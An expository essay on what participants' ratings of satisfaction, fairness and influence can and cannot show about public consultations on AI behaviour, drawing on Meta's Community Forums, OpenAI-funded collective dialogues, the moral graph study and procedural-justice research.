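# Participants' ratings of satisfaction, fairness and influence as measures of public input on AI norms

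## What participants are asked and what the answers measure

Companies and public bodies sometimes ask members of the public how AI systems should behave, and they usually end by surveying participants about the process. Suppose a chatbot company brings four hundred people together for a weekend. They read a briefing, discuss in small groups whether the chatbot should answer medical questions or take sides in political arguments, and question experts. Before they leave, the company asks them to rate, from 0 to 10, how valuable the event was, how fair the discussion was and how much their input will matter. Their answers are participant ratings, which are judgments about the process rather than opinions about the chatbot.

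Meta has run several such events, called Community Forums. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes one about the principles a generative AI chatbot should follow. Meta wanted the results to complement the advice it already took from experts and academics. Another forum, in November 2025, dealt with AI glasses and other wearable devices. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), which organised that forum with Meta, reported that 87% of the US participants rated the event valuable overall.

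### Who keeps the decision

In a consultative process, such as Meta's forums, the organiser hears the participants but keeps the whole decision. In its *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* (2026), Meta uses the word "consultations" and says its product teams receive briefings on the findings. On its general page about the forums, the company commits to letting the findings "inform product and policy decisions", but neither phrase obliges a product team to change a product.

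In a binding process, the organiser promises in advance to adopt what the participants decide. In some other processes, the organiser must respond to the participants but need not adopt their decisions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, holds that a public authority should publicly commit to responding to recommendations or acting on them. An authority can keep that commitment while rejecting every recommendation, provided it explains why.

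Psychologists who study fairness distinguish voice (also called process control), which is the chance to state one's views to a decision-maker, from decision control, which is power over the outcome. A consultative process offers voice without decision control. Most of the difficulty in interpreting participants' ratings comes from questions that do not make clear which of the two they are about.

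### What the questions are about

Surveys of participants ask about several different things, and a person can score high on one and low on another. For example, a participant in the chatbot forum may have wanted the chatbot to refuse medical questions and been in the minority. She may have enjoyed the weekend and thought the discussion fair, but expect the company to ignore the event, and still be willing to accept whatever rule it adopts.

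Satisfaction is how much a participant liked or valued the process or its result, and it matters which of the two a question asks about. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people tried three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities: joining a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving an interview to a single AI system that then wrote the budget alone. After each one, participants responded to the statement "I am satisfied with the outcome" and to a matching statement about the process. Many organisers instead ask a single general question, a practice the political scientist Peter Muhlberger warned against in a guide to measuring deliberation (*Report to the Deliberative Democracy Consortium*, 2007). He pointed out that someone who disliked the experience may have quarrelled with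 another participant, resented the payment or found the discussion too heated, and that the answer doesn't show which. The reasons for a favourable answer are just as hard to identify.

Perceived procedural fairness is how fair a participant thinks the process for reaching a decision was, regardless of the decision itself. Anthis and colleagues asked participants to rate, among other things, the extent to which each process had "been free of bias", from 1 (to a small extent) to 5 (to a large extent).

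Perceived influence is a participant's belief that their input affected, or will affect, a decision. Survey questions need to make clear which decision they mean, because there are usually two. Participants produce something, such as a set of recommendations, and the organiser then decides what to do with it. The OECD's model survey includes a question on how far members felt "that your contributions made it into the recommendations". A participant in a purely consultative process could truthfully answer 10 out of 10 even if the organiser then discarded the recommendations. Measuring whether participants expect the organiser to act on the recommendations requires a separate question.

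Efficacy concerns people's standing in public life more generally, and has two forms. Internal efficacy is a person's belief that they can understand and take part in public decisions, and external efficacy is the belief that those in power respond to people like them. The American National Election Studies, a long-running series of surveys of US voters, has standard questions for both. Interviewers ask whether politics and government sometimes seem too complicated for a person like the respondent to understand (internal), and whether public officials care much what people like the respondent think (external). An AI company would have to put its own name in the second question to learn what participants think of the company, because the original wording measures their view of the government.

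Acceptance of the outcome is willingness to go along with a decision, including one the participant did not want. For the closest question in the OECD survey, members imagine that they are the authority that convened them: "Would you implement the recommendations the deliberative process produced?" The six possible answers range from all of them to none. This question measures endorsement, which differs from acceptance because a person may accept a rule they would never have written.

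Outcome favourability is how closely the decision matches what the person wanted. It is easy to confuse with nearly all the measures above, but an evaluator can calculate it without asking for a rating. In a separate experiment with simulated people, Anthis and colleagues recorded each one's preferred budget, added up its differences from the budget the group adopted, halved the total and subtracted the result from 100. If someone wanted to give four priorities 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group gave each 25 percent, the differences add up to 40 points and the score is 80. The researchers used this score to study influence, which is reasonable when comparing thousands of discussions under randomly varied instructions. For a single participant it measures only favourability, because someone who already wanted an even split would score 100 without persuading anyone.

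### The main questionnaires

Three instruments recur in this field, and they come from quite different places.

Jason Colquitt, who studies fairness at work, published the most widely used scale of procedural justice in 2001. Its seven questions cover rules that a fair procedure should follow. Respondents are asked whether they could express their views, had influence over the outcome and could appeal it, and whether the procedure was consistent, unbiased, ethical and based on accurate information. Colquitt et al. (2015) later observed that self-report scales like this one measure how far a decision-maker adhered to such rules, but not how far they violated them. A low score may therefore mean that participants saw an injustice, or only that they saw little sign of fairness.

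The scale also combines voice, influence and impartiality into one total, although there is some evidence that they do not belong together. In *A step toward a common measure of organizational justice*, Maharee-Lawler, Rodwell and Noblet (2014) analysed answers from a public-sector setting and found signs that voice forms a factor of its own, meaning that the answers about voice rose and fell together and somewhat apart from the rest. In AI consultations, a combined score can hide a participant's belief that they had little influence. Anthis and colleagues left out the questions on voice and appeal and kept the other five. If a participant answers 1 on influence, the lowest possible, and 5 on consistency, bias, accuracy and ethics, the average is a fairness score of 4.2 out of 5.

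The second instrument comes from product testing. Arnold Lund published the USE questionnaire (usefulness, satisfaction and ease of use) in 2001 for software, hardware and services. Its satisfaction part, which HRI Scale Database's *USE Questionnaire* (2025) reproduces in full, has seven statements, including "I would recommend it to a friend", "It is wonderful" and "I feel I need to have it". None of the seven mentions a decision. Anthis and colleagues dropped the statements about needing to have it and about fun, and applied the other five to their three processes. The database, a catalogue of scales that researchers use to study how people interact with robots, rates USE at 23% because Lund's paper met three of the database's thirteen guidelines for developing a scale. Lund reported no test of reliability (whether the questions give consistent results) or validity (whether they measure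 what they are supposed to). Later users may have done these tests, but anyone who cites USE satisfaction scores for a consultation is relying on a measure that its original publication does little to support.

The third was written for citizens' assemblies and similar bodies. The OECD intended its *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* to set a minimum standard for evaluating them. The full text is available as *Evaluation Guidelines* (2022) from newDemocracy, an Australian foundation that promotes citizens' juries. It includes a survey of fifty questions for members, none of which asks about overall satisfaction. Instead, members say how much they agree that "you and your views were heard", whether anyone dominated the discussion, whether they felt pressure to agree with others, and how neutral the facilitators were. The OECD described the survey as new and not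 yet tested in different contexts, and some of its wording is faulty. For example, a member who is asked whether the length of the process was appropriate can choose "Yes" or "No, I think the amount of time was just right".

These three forms cover different things. Colquitt's covers a procedure that somebody applied to the participants, Lund's covers a product they used, and the OECD's largely covers a conversation they had. Two consultations that report "high ratings" from different forms may therefore not have found the same thing. Muhlberger advises asking at least three questions about each thing being measured, checking that the answers correlate, and averaging them. An organiser who asks only one question each about value, fairness and influence cannot make that check.

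### From answers to published figures

Organisers usually report the answers as a mean, as the share of people above a cut-off, as a change from before to after, or as a difference between groups in standard deviations. The same answers can give a very different impression depending on which measure is reported.

One hundred imaginary participants in the chatbot forum rate its value from 0 to 10. The organiser counts any answer of 6 or more as "valuable". The table shows two possible sets of answers.

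| Score | Forum A: people | Forum B: people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 60 | 0 |
| 7 | 20 | 0 |
| 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Share at 6 or above | 87% | 87% |
| Mean | 5.87 | 8.67 |

In both imaginary forums, "87% found it valuable". But most people in Forum A chose 6, the first number above the midpoint, and the mean is only 5.87. With a cut-off of 7, only 27% of Forum A would have been counted as finding the event valuable, and with a cut-off of 8, only 7%. Forum B's share would have stayed at 87% with either cut-off. If the cut-off is 6 and answers are whole numbers, a share of 87% is compatible with any mean from 5.22 (everyone above the line answers 6 and everyone below it 0) to 9.35 (everyone above it answers 10 and everyone below it 5). The text of the Stanford report on Meta's wearables forum gives the real 87% without a cut-off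 or a mean, so readers cannot tell from it which imaginary forum the real one resembles.

A mean can also mislead, since a lukewarm group and a divided one can have the same average. Publishing the whole distribution is safest and takes only one small table.

Before-and-after change is the natural way to report anything participants could have answered before the event, such as efficacy, knowledge or an opinion about the issue. It can't measure the value of the event itself, because nobody can rate an event they have not attended. Some organisers ask participants afterwards whether they have changed. Muhlberger advised against this because participants know what the organiser hopes to hear, and recommended asking the same question before and after and comparing the answers.

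The share of participants who support a proposal can rise while the mean rating barely changes. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked participants, before and after a discussion, about a proposal that AI glasses should work out what to record but ask the wearer's permission first. Support rose from 41.3% to 46.0% and opposition rose from 29.4% to 32.9%, while the share without an opinion fell from 14.9% to 4.4%. The mean went from 5.565 to 5.606, a change well within what chance would produce. A report that discussion increased support for the proposal would be accurate, even though participants had not moved towards it on average.

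The last method expresses the difference between groups, or between the same people's answers under different conditions, in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their mean; in Forum A it is about 1.7 points. If a second group with a similar spread averaged half a point less, the difference would be about 0.3 standard deviations. Researchers like this unit because it lets them compare results from five-point and ten-point scales. Anthis and colleagues report one comparison in both forms. People rated the process with agent representatives 6.9 out of 10 and the single AI system 6.1, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. The difference in standard deviations doesn't show whether the ratings were high or low, and it could be the same for two processes that people strongly disliked.

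They report as their headline result that agent representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI system and direct discussion. That percentage matches the adapted USE questions, on which representatives scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single system and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it. The same participants in the same study also rated their satisfaction on a ten-point question and while each process was under way. Dividing the corresponding differences gives 58% on the ten-point question and 40% on the ratings made during the process.

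### Perceived and normative legitimacy

Organisers usually collect ratings to show that people who didn't take part also have some reason to accept the resulting norm. This is commonly called legitimacy, which has two meanings. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a decision or decision-maker deserves acceptance, while normative legitimacy is whether it in fact does, by some stated standard. A survey can measure perceived legitimacy directly, but to assess normative legitimacy, somebody has to name the standard and defend it.

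In the deliberative view of democracy, which owes most to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a collective decision is legitimate when people reach it by exchanging reasons and the better argument prevails over coercion and bargaining power. Muhlberger, drawing on the same tradition, adds that everyone with a stake should in principle have an equal chance to affect the topic, content and outcome of the discussion.

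If the chatbot company removed the most awkward question from the agenda before the four hundred people arrived, and told none of them, they might still sincerely rate the weekend 9 out of 10 for fairness. The process would nevertheless be defective by the standard of equality, because the participants had no chance to affect the topic. Conversely, people may leave a scrupulously run assembly tired, outvoted and annoyed, and give it a lower rating as a result. Theorists disagree about whether participants' own judgments should count among the standards, and so help to make a process legitimate, or merely record that it seemed legitimate.

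If 87% of participants answer a survey favorably, a company may want to claim that they thought their time was well spent, that they felt heard, that their input changed the chatbot's rules, that they reasoned well together, that the wider public would accept the result, or that the rules deserve to be accepted. The first claim is close to what participants were asked. Each of the others needs a further premise or more evidence.

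## What participants in AI consultations have reported

Most of the published ratings come from the forums Meta runs with Stanford and from two research projects that tested new ways of writing rules for chatbots. Nearly all the ratings are high. Other organisers, including OpenAI in 2025, described what they learned from the public without reporting what participants thought of the process.

### Meta's forums

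Meta held its first forum on generative AI over a weekend in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,545 participants, with 336 in Brazil, 402 in Germany, 414 in Spain and 393 in the United States. Participants in each country deliberated separately. They considered 38 proposals on matters such as whether a chatbot must tell users it is a bot and whether people should be free to use one for romance. They met in small video groups moderated by Stanford's software and put questions to panels of experts between discussions.

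Afterwards, participants rated the value of the small groups, the briefing materials, the expert panels and the event as a whole. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10. The event scored 8 or higher in every country, and the small groups scored above 8. These must be national averages, since it is unlikely that all 1,545 people gave an 8 or higher. Brazilians were the most favourable, with "most ratings at 8 or above", so some aspects scored lower even there. Participants also rated Meta itself, but the written findings don't highlight a score for the company.

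The people who gave these ratings went through several stages of selection. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels, and 5,476 of them expressed interest in taking part. Stanford invited 3,974 of those, of whom 38.9% became participants. The final survey's totals add up to 1,541 people, almost exactly the number the report counts as participants. People who attended on Saturday, disliked it and did not return are therefore probably missing from the ratings.

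The next forum, in October 2024, dealt with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. A further 1,033 people answered the surveys without deliberating, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Much less information is available about how participants judged this forum. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, reports that they "rated the forum highly" and felt it had exposed them to other perspectives. It gives no score for either finding, although it gives figures for other results, such as a rise in AI use among Turkish participants from nearly 70% to 84%. It is therefore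 unclear whether the rating matched the previous year's 8 out of 10 or was well below it.

For the November 2025 forum on AI glasses and other wearables, Meta lists 550 participants in India and the United States. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report on the US group covers 319 of them. In that group, 87% rated the event as a whole valuable, and smaller majorities said the same of the small groups, the issue guide and the expert panels. Different participants may have valued different parts, which would explain the gap more simply than general goodwill towards the event. If one person valued only the experts and another only the discussion, both could call the event valuable, but each part would have only one of them in its favour.

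This survey also asked about the software that ran the discussions. Over 90% of US participants agreed that it gave everyone a chance to take part, and majorities thought that it tried to make sure the group considered opposing arguments. But 20%, or about 64 people, agreed that it "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions". The other 80% did not necessarily all think the software was neutral, because they would include anyone who neither agreed nor disagreed.

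The software manages the queue of speakers, prompts quiet members, steps in when someone is uncivil and moves the group through the proposals and their pros and cons. Participants may have mistaken some of this for steering, or they may have noticed a real slant in the way it presented the arguments. The percentage alone doesn't show which. Some participants perceived attempts at influence and still rated the event valuable. They made up at least 7% of all participants, since 20% perceived such attempts and only 13% did not rate the event valuable.

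### What Meta does with the results

Participants in these forums could express their views but had no control over the decisions. Meta selected the countries for the 2023 forum and works with Stanford and other outside experts on the educational materials. An advisory committee vetted the briefings in 2023 and 2025. Stanford publishes the results.

Meta has promised to report back on how it uses the forums' findings. On its general page about the forums, Meta says it will publish updates on its progress, but warns that public input may take time to have an effect and may bear on several decisions. After the 2024 forum, organisers announced changes in response to feedback from stakeholders. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* lists fuller disclosure by Meta of how it was using the results, as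 well as planned calls with participants from every past forum since 2022 to tell them about the findings and Meta's response.

The clearest effect Meta claims is from an earlier forum, on bullying and harassment in virtual worlds. Meta says that forum played a "direct role" in its decision to offer mute assist, a tool based on automatic speech detection, to people who build worlds on its Horizon platform. For the 2024 forum on AI agents, Meta's page, updated in March 2026, describes what participants favoured but lists no product or policy that changed as a result. Meta may have made changes that it did not list there, but outsiders cannot use the page to check whether participants had any influence.

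Participants filled in the surveys after the deliberations but before Meta had done anything with the results, so an 8 out of 10 from October 2023 could reflect their hopes for what Meta would do but not its later actions. The later calls would have been a good occasion to ask for the ratings again.

### Collective dialogues for chatbot policy

One team in OpenAI's 2023 programme Democratic Inputs to AI published unusually detailed ratings in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023). The team tested whether a few people could produce a policy with broad public support in about two weeks, for about $10,000. They tried this three times with members of the US public, on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts.

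Each attempt involved three written online dialogues. In the first, 250 to 300 people learned about the issue, gave their views and voted on one another's answers. The team looked for answers that drew support across demographic groups, used GPT-4 to turn them into policy clauses, and chose by hand which clauses to keep. Experts then suggested revisions. In the second dialogue, 250 to 300 people commented on the revised draft, and the team changed it again. In the third, about 1,000 people read the finished policy and voted on it. The team paid participants $12 to $15 an hour.

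At the end of every dialogue, participants answered three questions about the process. The table shows the percentage who gave a favourable answer.

| Dialogue | What participants did | Enjoyable or meaningful | Trusted the process | Expected appropriate use of their input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Gave their views on the issue | 85% | 69% | 78% |
| Second | Commented on a draft | 87% | 76% | 77% |
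| Third | Voted on the finished policy | 89% | 82% | 82% |
| Published overall figure | | 87% | 75% | 79% |

Just before answering these questions, participants read a text about the goal of the wider project and how their own dialogue fitted into it. People probably need this kind of explanation to judge whether a process deserves trust, since they see only a fragment of it in a single dialogue. But the explanation came from the people asking for the ratings and may have raised the scores. Since every participant received it, there is no way to tell by how much.

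The overall figures also appear to give the three dialogues equal weight, even though the third had nearly two-thirds of the recruits. Weighting by the number of recruits would raise trust from 75% to about 79%. But about one recruit in ten did not complete their dialogue, and the questions came at the end. Even if all of those people would have answered unfavourably, the share who found the experience enjoyable or meaningful would still be high, at about 78% instead of 87%.

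Trust in the process was highest among the participants with the least opportunity to shape the policy. It was 69% in the first dialogue, where participants supplied the ideas for the policy, and 82% in the third, where they could only vote on a finished text. The groups also differed in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of influence. The third group learned how the policy had been developed and saw the result, which 75% to 81% of them supported, depending on the topic. The first group had to judge the process before the policy existed. Outcome favourability may therefore account for part of the difference in trust.

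Konya and colleagues also asked participants in two of the dialogues whether the public has useful insights for guiding how AI assistants answer difficult questions. The share who said yes rose each time from the start of the dialogue to the end. The question resembles a measure of internal efficacy, but participants judged the public's competence rather than their own.

The participants' votes determined how much support the team could report, but they did not put any policy into effect. The researchers called their work a proof of concept and listed developing policies for real AI systems among their future plans. They also acknowledged that the facilitators made many consequential choices, including what participants learned about the issue and which clauses entered the draft.

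### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked 500 people to help decide what a chatbot should pay attention to in difficult conversations. The sample matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person picked one of three cases: a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, or a user asking which weapons the January 6 rioters carried. A GPT-4 chatbot then interviewed them about what they would pay attention to there and wrote up their answer as a short "values card".

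Next, participants read three stories, also written by GPT-4, about fictional people who moved from one participant's value to another's, and voted on whether the person in each story had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers recorded a link from the first value to the second. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 links. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method originally used for web pages, and chose the highest-ranked ones as material for fine-tuning (further training) a language model.

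Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented and 89% thought the resulting graph was fair. Also, 70.3% agreed that they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% agreed that they had gained respect for the other participants.

The design probably contributed to the first figure, because participants could keep editing their card until they were satisfied with it before they moved on to voting. People who have just approved a description of their own values have good reason to feel represented, whatever happens to the description afterwards. The fairness question was about the graph, so the 89% measures how participants judged a result rather than perceived procedural fairness.

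The figure for respect is harder to interpret. The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and participants did not talk to one another. They knew the others through values cards written by GPT-4 and stories it invented, which the researchers had designed to make the change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants may really have come to respect strangers whose reasons were presented sympathetically, but GPT-4's skill as a writer may have affected their ratings as much as what the other participants thought.

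Participants affected the result more directly here than in Meta's forums, because a fixed rule turned their votes into a ranking. But the researchers chose the three cases and the rule, and the exercise was a case study to test their method. It gave participants no authority over a chatbot that the public uses.

### Consultations that reported opinions but no ratings

In November 2025, Stanford ran a forum on AI agents with six companies (Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft) and 503 participants from India and the United States. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes it as "putting everyday people at the center of decisions about AI agents". The companies' own statements are more modest. Joelle Pineau of Cohere said that participants' perspectives underscored the importance of areas the company already focused on, and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide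 Forum on AI Agents* calls the event a "public consultation" that helps companies understand what people expect. Both publications report what participants thought about agents, such as wanting to approve risky actions before an agent completed them, but neither includes ratings of the forum or a promise to adopt its conclusions. Stanford has announced another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies.

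OpenAI consulted the public on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranking four possible responses to each prompt and explaining their choice. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time.

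The 80% figure measures how often participants' rankings of chatbot responses matched one model's reading of the Model Spec. OpenAI did not ask participants to review the document itself, so the figure is not an approval rating. It is closer to a measure of outcome favourability than of satisfaction. A participant could agree with every ranking and still think it wrong for a company to settle such questions, or disagree with most of them and think the consultation admirable. OpenAI reports no ratings of the process that would distinguish these participants.

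In this case, it is unusually clear that OpenAI held the authority. Its researchers, with some help from AI, turned the participants' answers into proposed changes, and internal reviewers weighed these against safety policy, product plans and practical constraints. OpenAI adopted some changes, deferred some and rejected others. It also admitted that it had not checked the final proposals with the participants, so its interpretation might not match what they meant. OpenAI says greater legitimacy is a key goal of the work and worries that a heavily automated process may not provide enough of it. Asking the same 1,000 people a few questions about the process would have given at least a rough measure of how legitimate they thought it was.

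Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, went further in one respect by training a language model on principles drawn from public input. Members of the research team converted that input into the "constitution", the written principles for the model. The paper's list of team members' contributions covers collecting and analysing the public's statements, training the models and evaluating them, including a test of their political ideologies. The list does not include a survey of what participants thought of the process.

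Snohomish County, Washington, tried something closer to a traditional citizens' assembly, in which 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how the county should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the announcement of a public discussion about the assembly in November 2026, reports that members approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The residents had full control over what they recommended, but New America describes their role as helping to shape the county's answer, which is less than deciding it. The announcement contains no ratings from members. Their agreement on 35 recommendations shows that they could reach decisions together, but not whether they thought the county would listen.

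### High scores and the missing question

Every consultation with published scores received favourable ratings from most participants, and none of them bound a company to do anything. These ratings can't show whether people mind lacking real power, because there is no binding process on record to compare them with. If such a process had scored 9.5 where Meta's forum scored 8, participants would evidently have cared a good deal about who made the decision. Anthis and colleagues compared processes directly, but in an experiment rather than a consultation by an organisation with a decision to make.

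The largest gap concerns perceived influence. None of the written findings gives the share of participants who expected a company to change anything because of what they had said. The nearest figure comes from the collective dialogues, where 79% believed that their input would be used appropriately. A participant could believe that while expecting only that the researchers would analyse the answers honestly and publish them. Similarly, participants who felt well represented by a moral graph did not necessarily expect an AI company to use it. The wearables survey did ask about influence, but the question was whether the platform was influencing the participants.

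The findings also do not show whether participants would accept a rule they had argued against, or whether they came away thinking that AI companies respond to people like them. Konya and colleagues' results give some reason to think that participants would give lower scores on such questions. In the first dialogue, 85% of participants found the experience enjoyable or meaningful and 69% trusted the process, so at least 16% enjoyed it or found it meaningful but did not say they trusted it.

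## The case that participants' judgments help make a process legitimate

Even if a company's survey measures only perceived legitimacy, the company could argue that the scores deserve weight because participants' judgments are part of what makes a process legitimate. On this view, a procedure that people experience as insulting or rigged has failed in one of its purposes. The view draws mostly on the work of psychologists who studied courts, police forces and workplaces, and the best evidence for it comes from lawsuits rather than consultations about AI.

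### Voice and decision control

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began studying which ways of settling a dispute people consider fair. They distinguished voice, which is control over the process, from control over the decision. MacCoun (2005) explains in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* that people who bargain keep both. In mediation they give up some control over the process but can still refuse the result. In an adversarial trial each side presents its own case and a judge decides. When an inquisitor both investigates and decides, the parties have neither.

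Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine various conflicts and ways of resolving them. They left out words such as "lawyer" and "judge" so that the students would not simply choose the system they knew. A strong majority thought the adversarial procedure was the fairest. Other researchers later found the same in European countries with inquisitorial courts, while people in Asian countries tended to divide their support between the adversarial procedure and mediation. Many people seem willing to let someone else decide if they can present their case, even through a representative. In *How Litigants Evaluate the Characteristics of Legal Procedures*, a survey of 413 litigants in three US states, people whose cases had just begun preferred a third party to have control, and particularly liked having an attorney speak for them.

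In Meta's forums, as in a trial, someone other than the participants makes the decision. But unlike a judge, who should have no stake in the result, Meta has a commercial interest in it. Participants also have less control over the process than litigants do, because the organisers choose the proposals and prepare the briefings. People who would accept a judge's decision after a fair hearing might reasonably be warier of a company's decision.

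Thibaut and Walker thought people valued voice because it improved their chances of a fair result. If that were the only reason, a consultation that could not change the decision would be worth very little to its participants. According to MacCoun, later research has confirmed that voice makes procedures seem fairer, but has given less support to Thibaut and Walker's explanation.

### Being heard as a full member

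The psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind proposed the main alternative, the group-value account, in 1988. People depend on the groups they belong to and risk being neglected or excluded by them, so they look for signs of their standing in how the group's authorities treat them. When an official hears out or dismisses their views, they learn whether they count as full members.

Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), in *Procedural Context and Culture*, name three things people look for in an authority: good intentions toward them (trust in benevolence), the respect due to a full member (status recognition), and decisions based on the facts (neutrality). They asked 729 students in the United States, Germany and Hong Kong to recall a recent dispute, and had American and Japanese students judge an imaginary one. In both studies, these three relational judgments appeared to explain the effect of voice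 on perceived fairness, as the group-value account predicts. If voice mattered for some other reason, students who reported more of it should still have judged the procedure fairer after the researchers took the three judgments into account. Correlations among students' answers can't prove what caused what.

Trust in benevolence was more closely tied to fairness in disputes that involved a third party. The researchers had expected this, because people who hand power to somebody else have reason to worry about how that person will use it. By the same reasoning, trust should matter a great deal when a company keeps the power to decide. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* similarly reports that, among the public, the perceived legitimacy of courts depended more on whether judges seemed trustworthy and concerned about the public than on whether courts gave people a voice or acted neutrally.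 A survey that covers only whether everyone had a chance to speak may therefore miss the judgment that matters most to participants.

The group-value account explains why people might value a consultation even if the company does not follow their advice, and it fits a 1990 experiment in which being heard raised fairness ratings even when the decision was already final. But the account assumes that participants belong to the group consulting them. Citizens belong to the county or country that convenes an assembly, whereas people who use Meta's products do not belong to Meta in the same way, and people who use none of them have even less connection to it. This could matter a good deal, because MacCoun cites studies of American workers and of English teachers in Japan in which fair treatment mattered more in conflicts within a group and a favourable outcome mattered more in conflicts between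 groups. A defender could plausibly reply that the relevant group is the public, and that a company recognises the public's standing simply by asking its opinion, but the studies of courts and workplaces did not test this.

### Participants as witnesses

Some facts about a process are available mainly to the people who went through it. A transcript of the chatbot forum would show who spoke and for how long, but not that one woman stayed quiet because the previous speaker had sneered at her, or that a man voted on a proposal he had misunderstood because the moderator was in a hurry. Participants can say directly whether they felt silenced, rushed, confused or respected, while everyone else has to infer it. *Procedure*, an article by LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, including Thibaut and Walker, makes the stronger claim that in a democracy nobody can identify acceptable procedures without considering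 how participants perceive them.

Lind, MacCoun and Hensler (1990), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, interviewed personal injury litigants in three state courts and found that their judgments of fairness had little to do with the outcome, cost or length of the case. Litigants considered trials and arbitration hearings fairer than private settlements, apparently because they thought the hearings treated their case with more respect. An administrator could not have discovered this from the court's records on money and delay alone. The litigants were also less satisfied with the results of settlement conferences led by a judge than with settlements they reached privately, so they did not simply approve of whatever a court offered them.

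Outsiders can sometimes check this kind of testimony. In one study of malpractice suits that MacCoun describes, 13% of mothers whose infants had been injured or had died complained that doctors would not listen. Other researchers analysed recordings of office visits and found that primary care physicians who had never been sued spent more time with patients than those who had, and more often asked for patients' opinions and checked that they understood. Surgeons with and without claims showed no such difference. The recordings involved different doctors, so they don't confirm the mothers' accounts, but they suggest that patients who complain about not being heard are often describing something real.

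Participants can report reliably only on what they can observe. They know whether someone interrupted them, but not what a briefing left out or whether anyone at the company read their recommendations. Some people in Meta's wearables forum thought the discussion software sometimes tried to influence their group, which gave the organisers a good reason to examine it. The organisers would have had to examine it even if every participant had called it neutral.

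### Acceptance by those who lose

Almost any rule about AI will disappoint some people. Those who get the rule they wanted have a reason to accept it however the company reached it, so the procedure matters most for those who lose. In elections, for example, a defeated party gives up power even though it still believes its policies were better. If a legitimate procedure must secure this kind of acceptance, the losers' opinion of it is evidence of whether it has succeeded, and an expert's judgment that the procedure was fair can't substitute for their acceptance.

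There is good evidence that procedural fairness affects people's reactions more when the outcome is bad. This was the typical finding across the 45 independent samples that Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, which included people facing layoffs, pay freezes and a smoking ban. In one experiment, participants did clerical work for either fair or unfair pay. The experimenter also varied how validly he measured their performance and how considerately he treated them. Participants stole the most money when both the pay and the procedure were unfair. The studies measured such different reactions that Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not combine them into a single estimate, so their review shows that the pattern is common but not how strong it is.

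The pattern also appears in public participation, which is closer to consultations on AI. A project funded by the US National Science Foundation studied public dialogues about environmental and other risks (its report is on Grantome, a database of research grants). Participants who felt that the process had properly considered the beliefs and values of everyone affected found the decision acceptable even if they disagreed with it.

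On this argument, an average over all participants is the wrong figure to report. Suppose that 280 of the 400 people in the chatbot forum want the chatbot to answer medical questions, 120 do not, and the company sides with the majority. If 90% of the winners and 40% of the losers call the process fair, the overall figure is 75%, the same as if 75% of each group did. Only in the second case do most of the losers call the process fair. To distinguish these cases, the company would have to survey participants after announcing its decision and report the two groups separately.

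### Agreement on procedure when people disagree about the norm

People disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss abortion frankly with a teenager, and more evidence won't settle every part of that disagreement. The company that makes the chatbot still has to decide how it will respond. People who can't agree on the answer may be able to agree on a fair way to choose one, and that may be the only agreement they can reach.

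Legal philosophers have made this argument about laws. In a chapter of *Procedural Justice and Relational Theory* (Meyerson, Mackenzie and MacDermott, 2021), Sarah Sorial argues that people who disagree with a law must still comply with it if the procedure behind it was democratic, transparent and based on good reasons. She quotes the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who thinks a law deserves respect because "this, for the time being, is what the community has come up with". Opponents may campaign to repeal it, but they should not treat it as if it did not exist.

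Thibaut and Walker also thought that the right procedure depends on the kind of disagreement. They recommended inquisitorial procedures for disputes about the truth and adversarial ones for conflicts of interest. When a dispute is about the truth, we can judge a procedure by how often it finds the truth. In a conflict of interest, we may have little to judge it by except whether everyone had a fair hearing. MacCoun doubts that this division works in practice, and most questions about AI norms would involve both kinds of disagreement. For example, whether a chatbot's medical answers harm people is a question of fact, but how much risk adults may choose to take is not. Even if participants agree that a process was fair, someone still has to find out whether the answers harm people.

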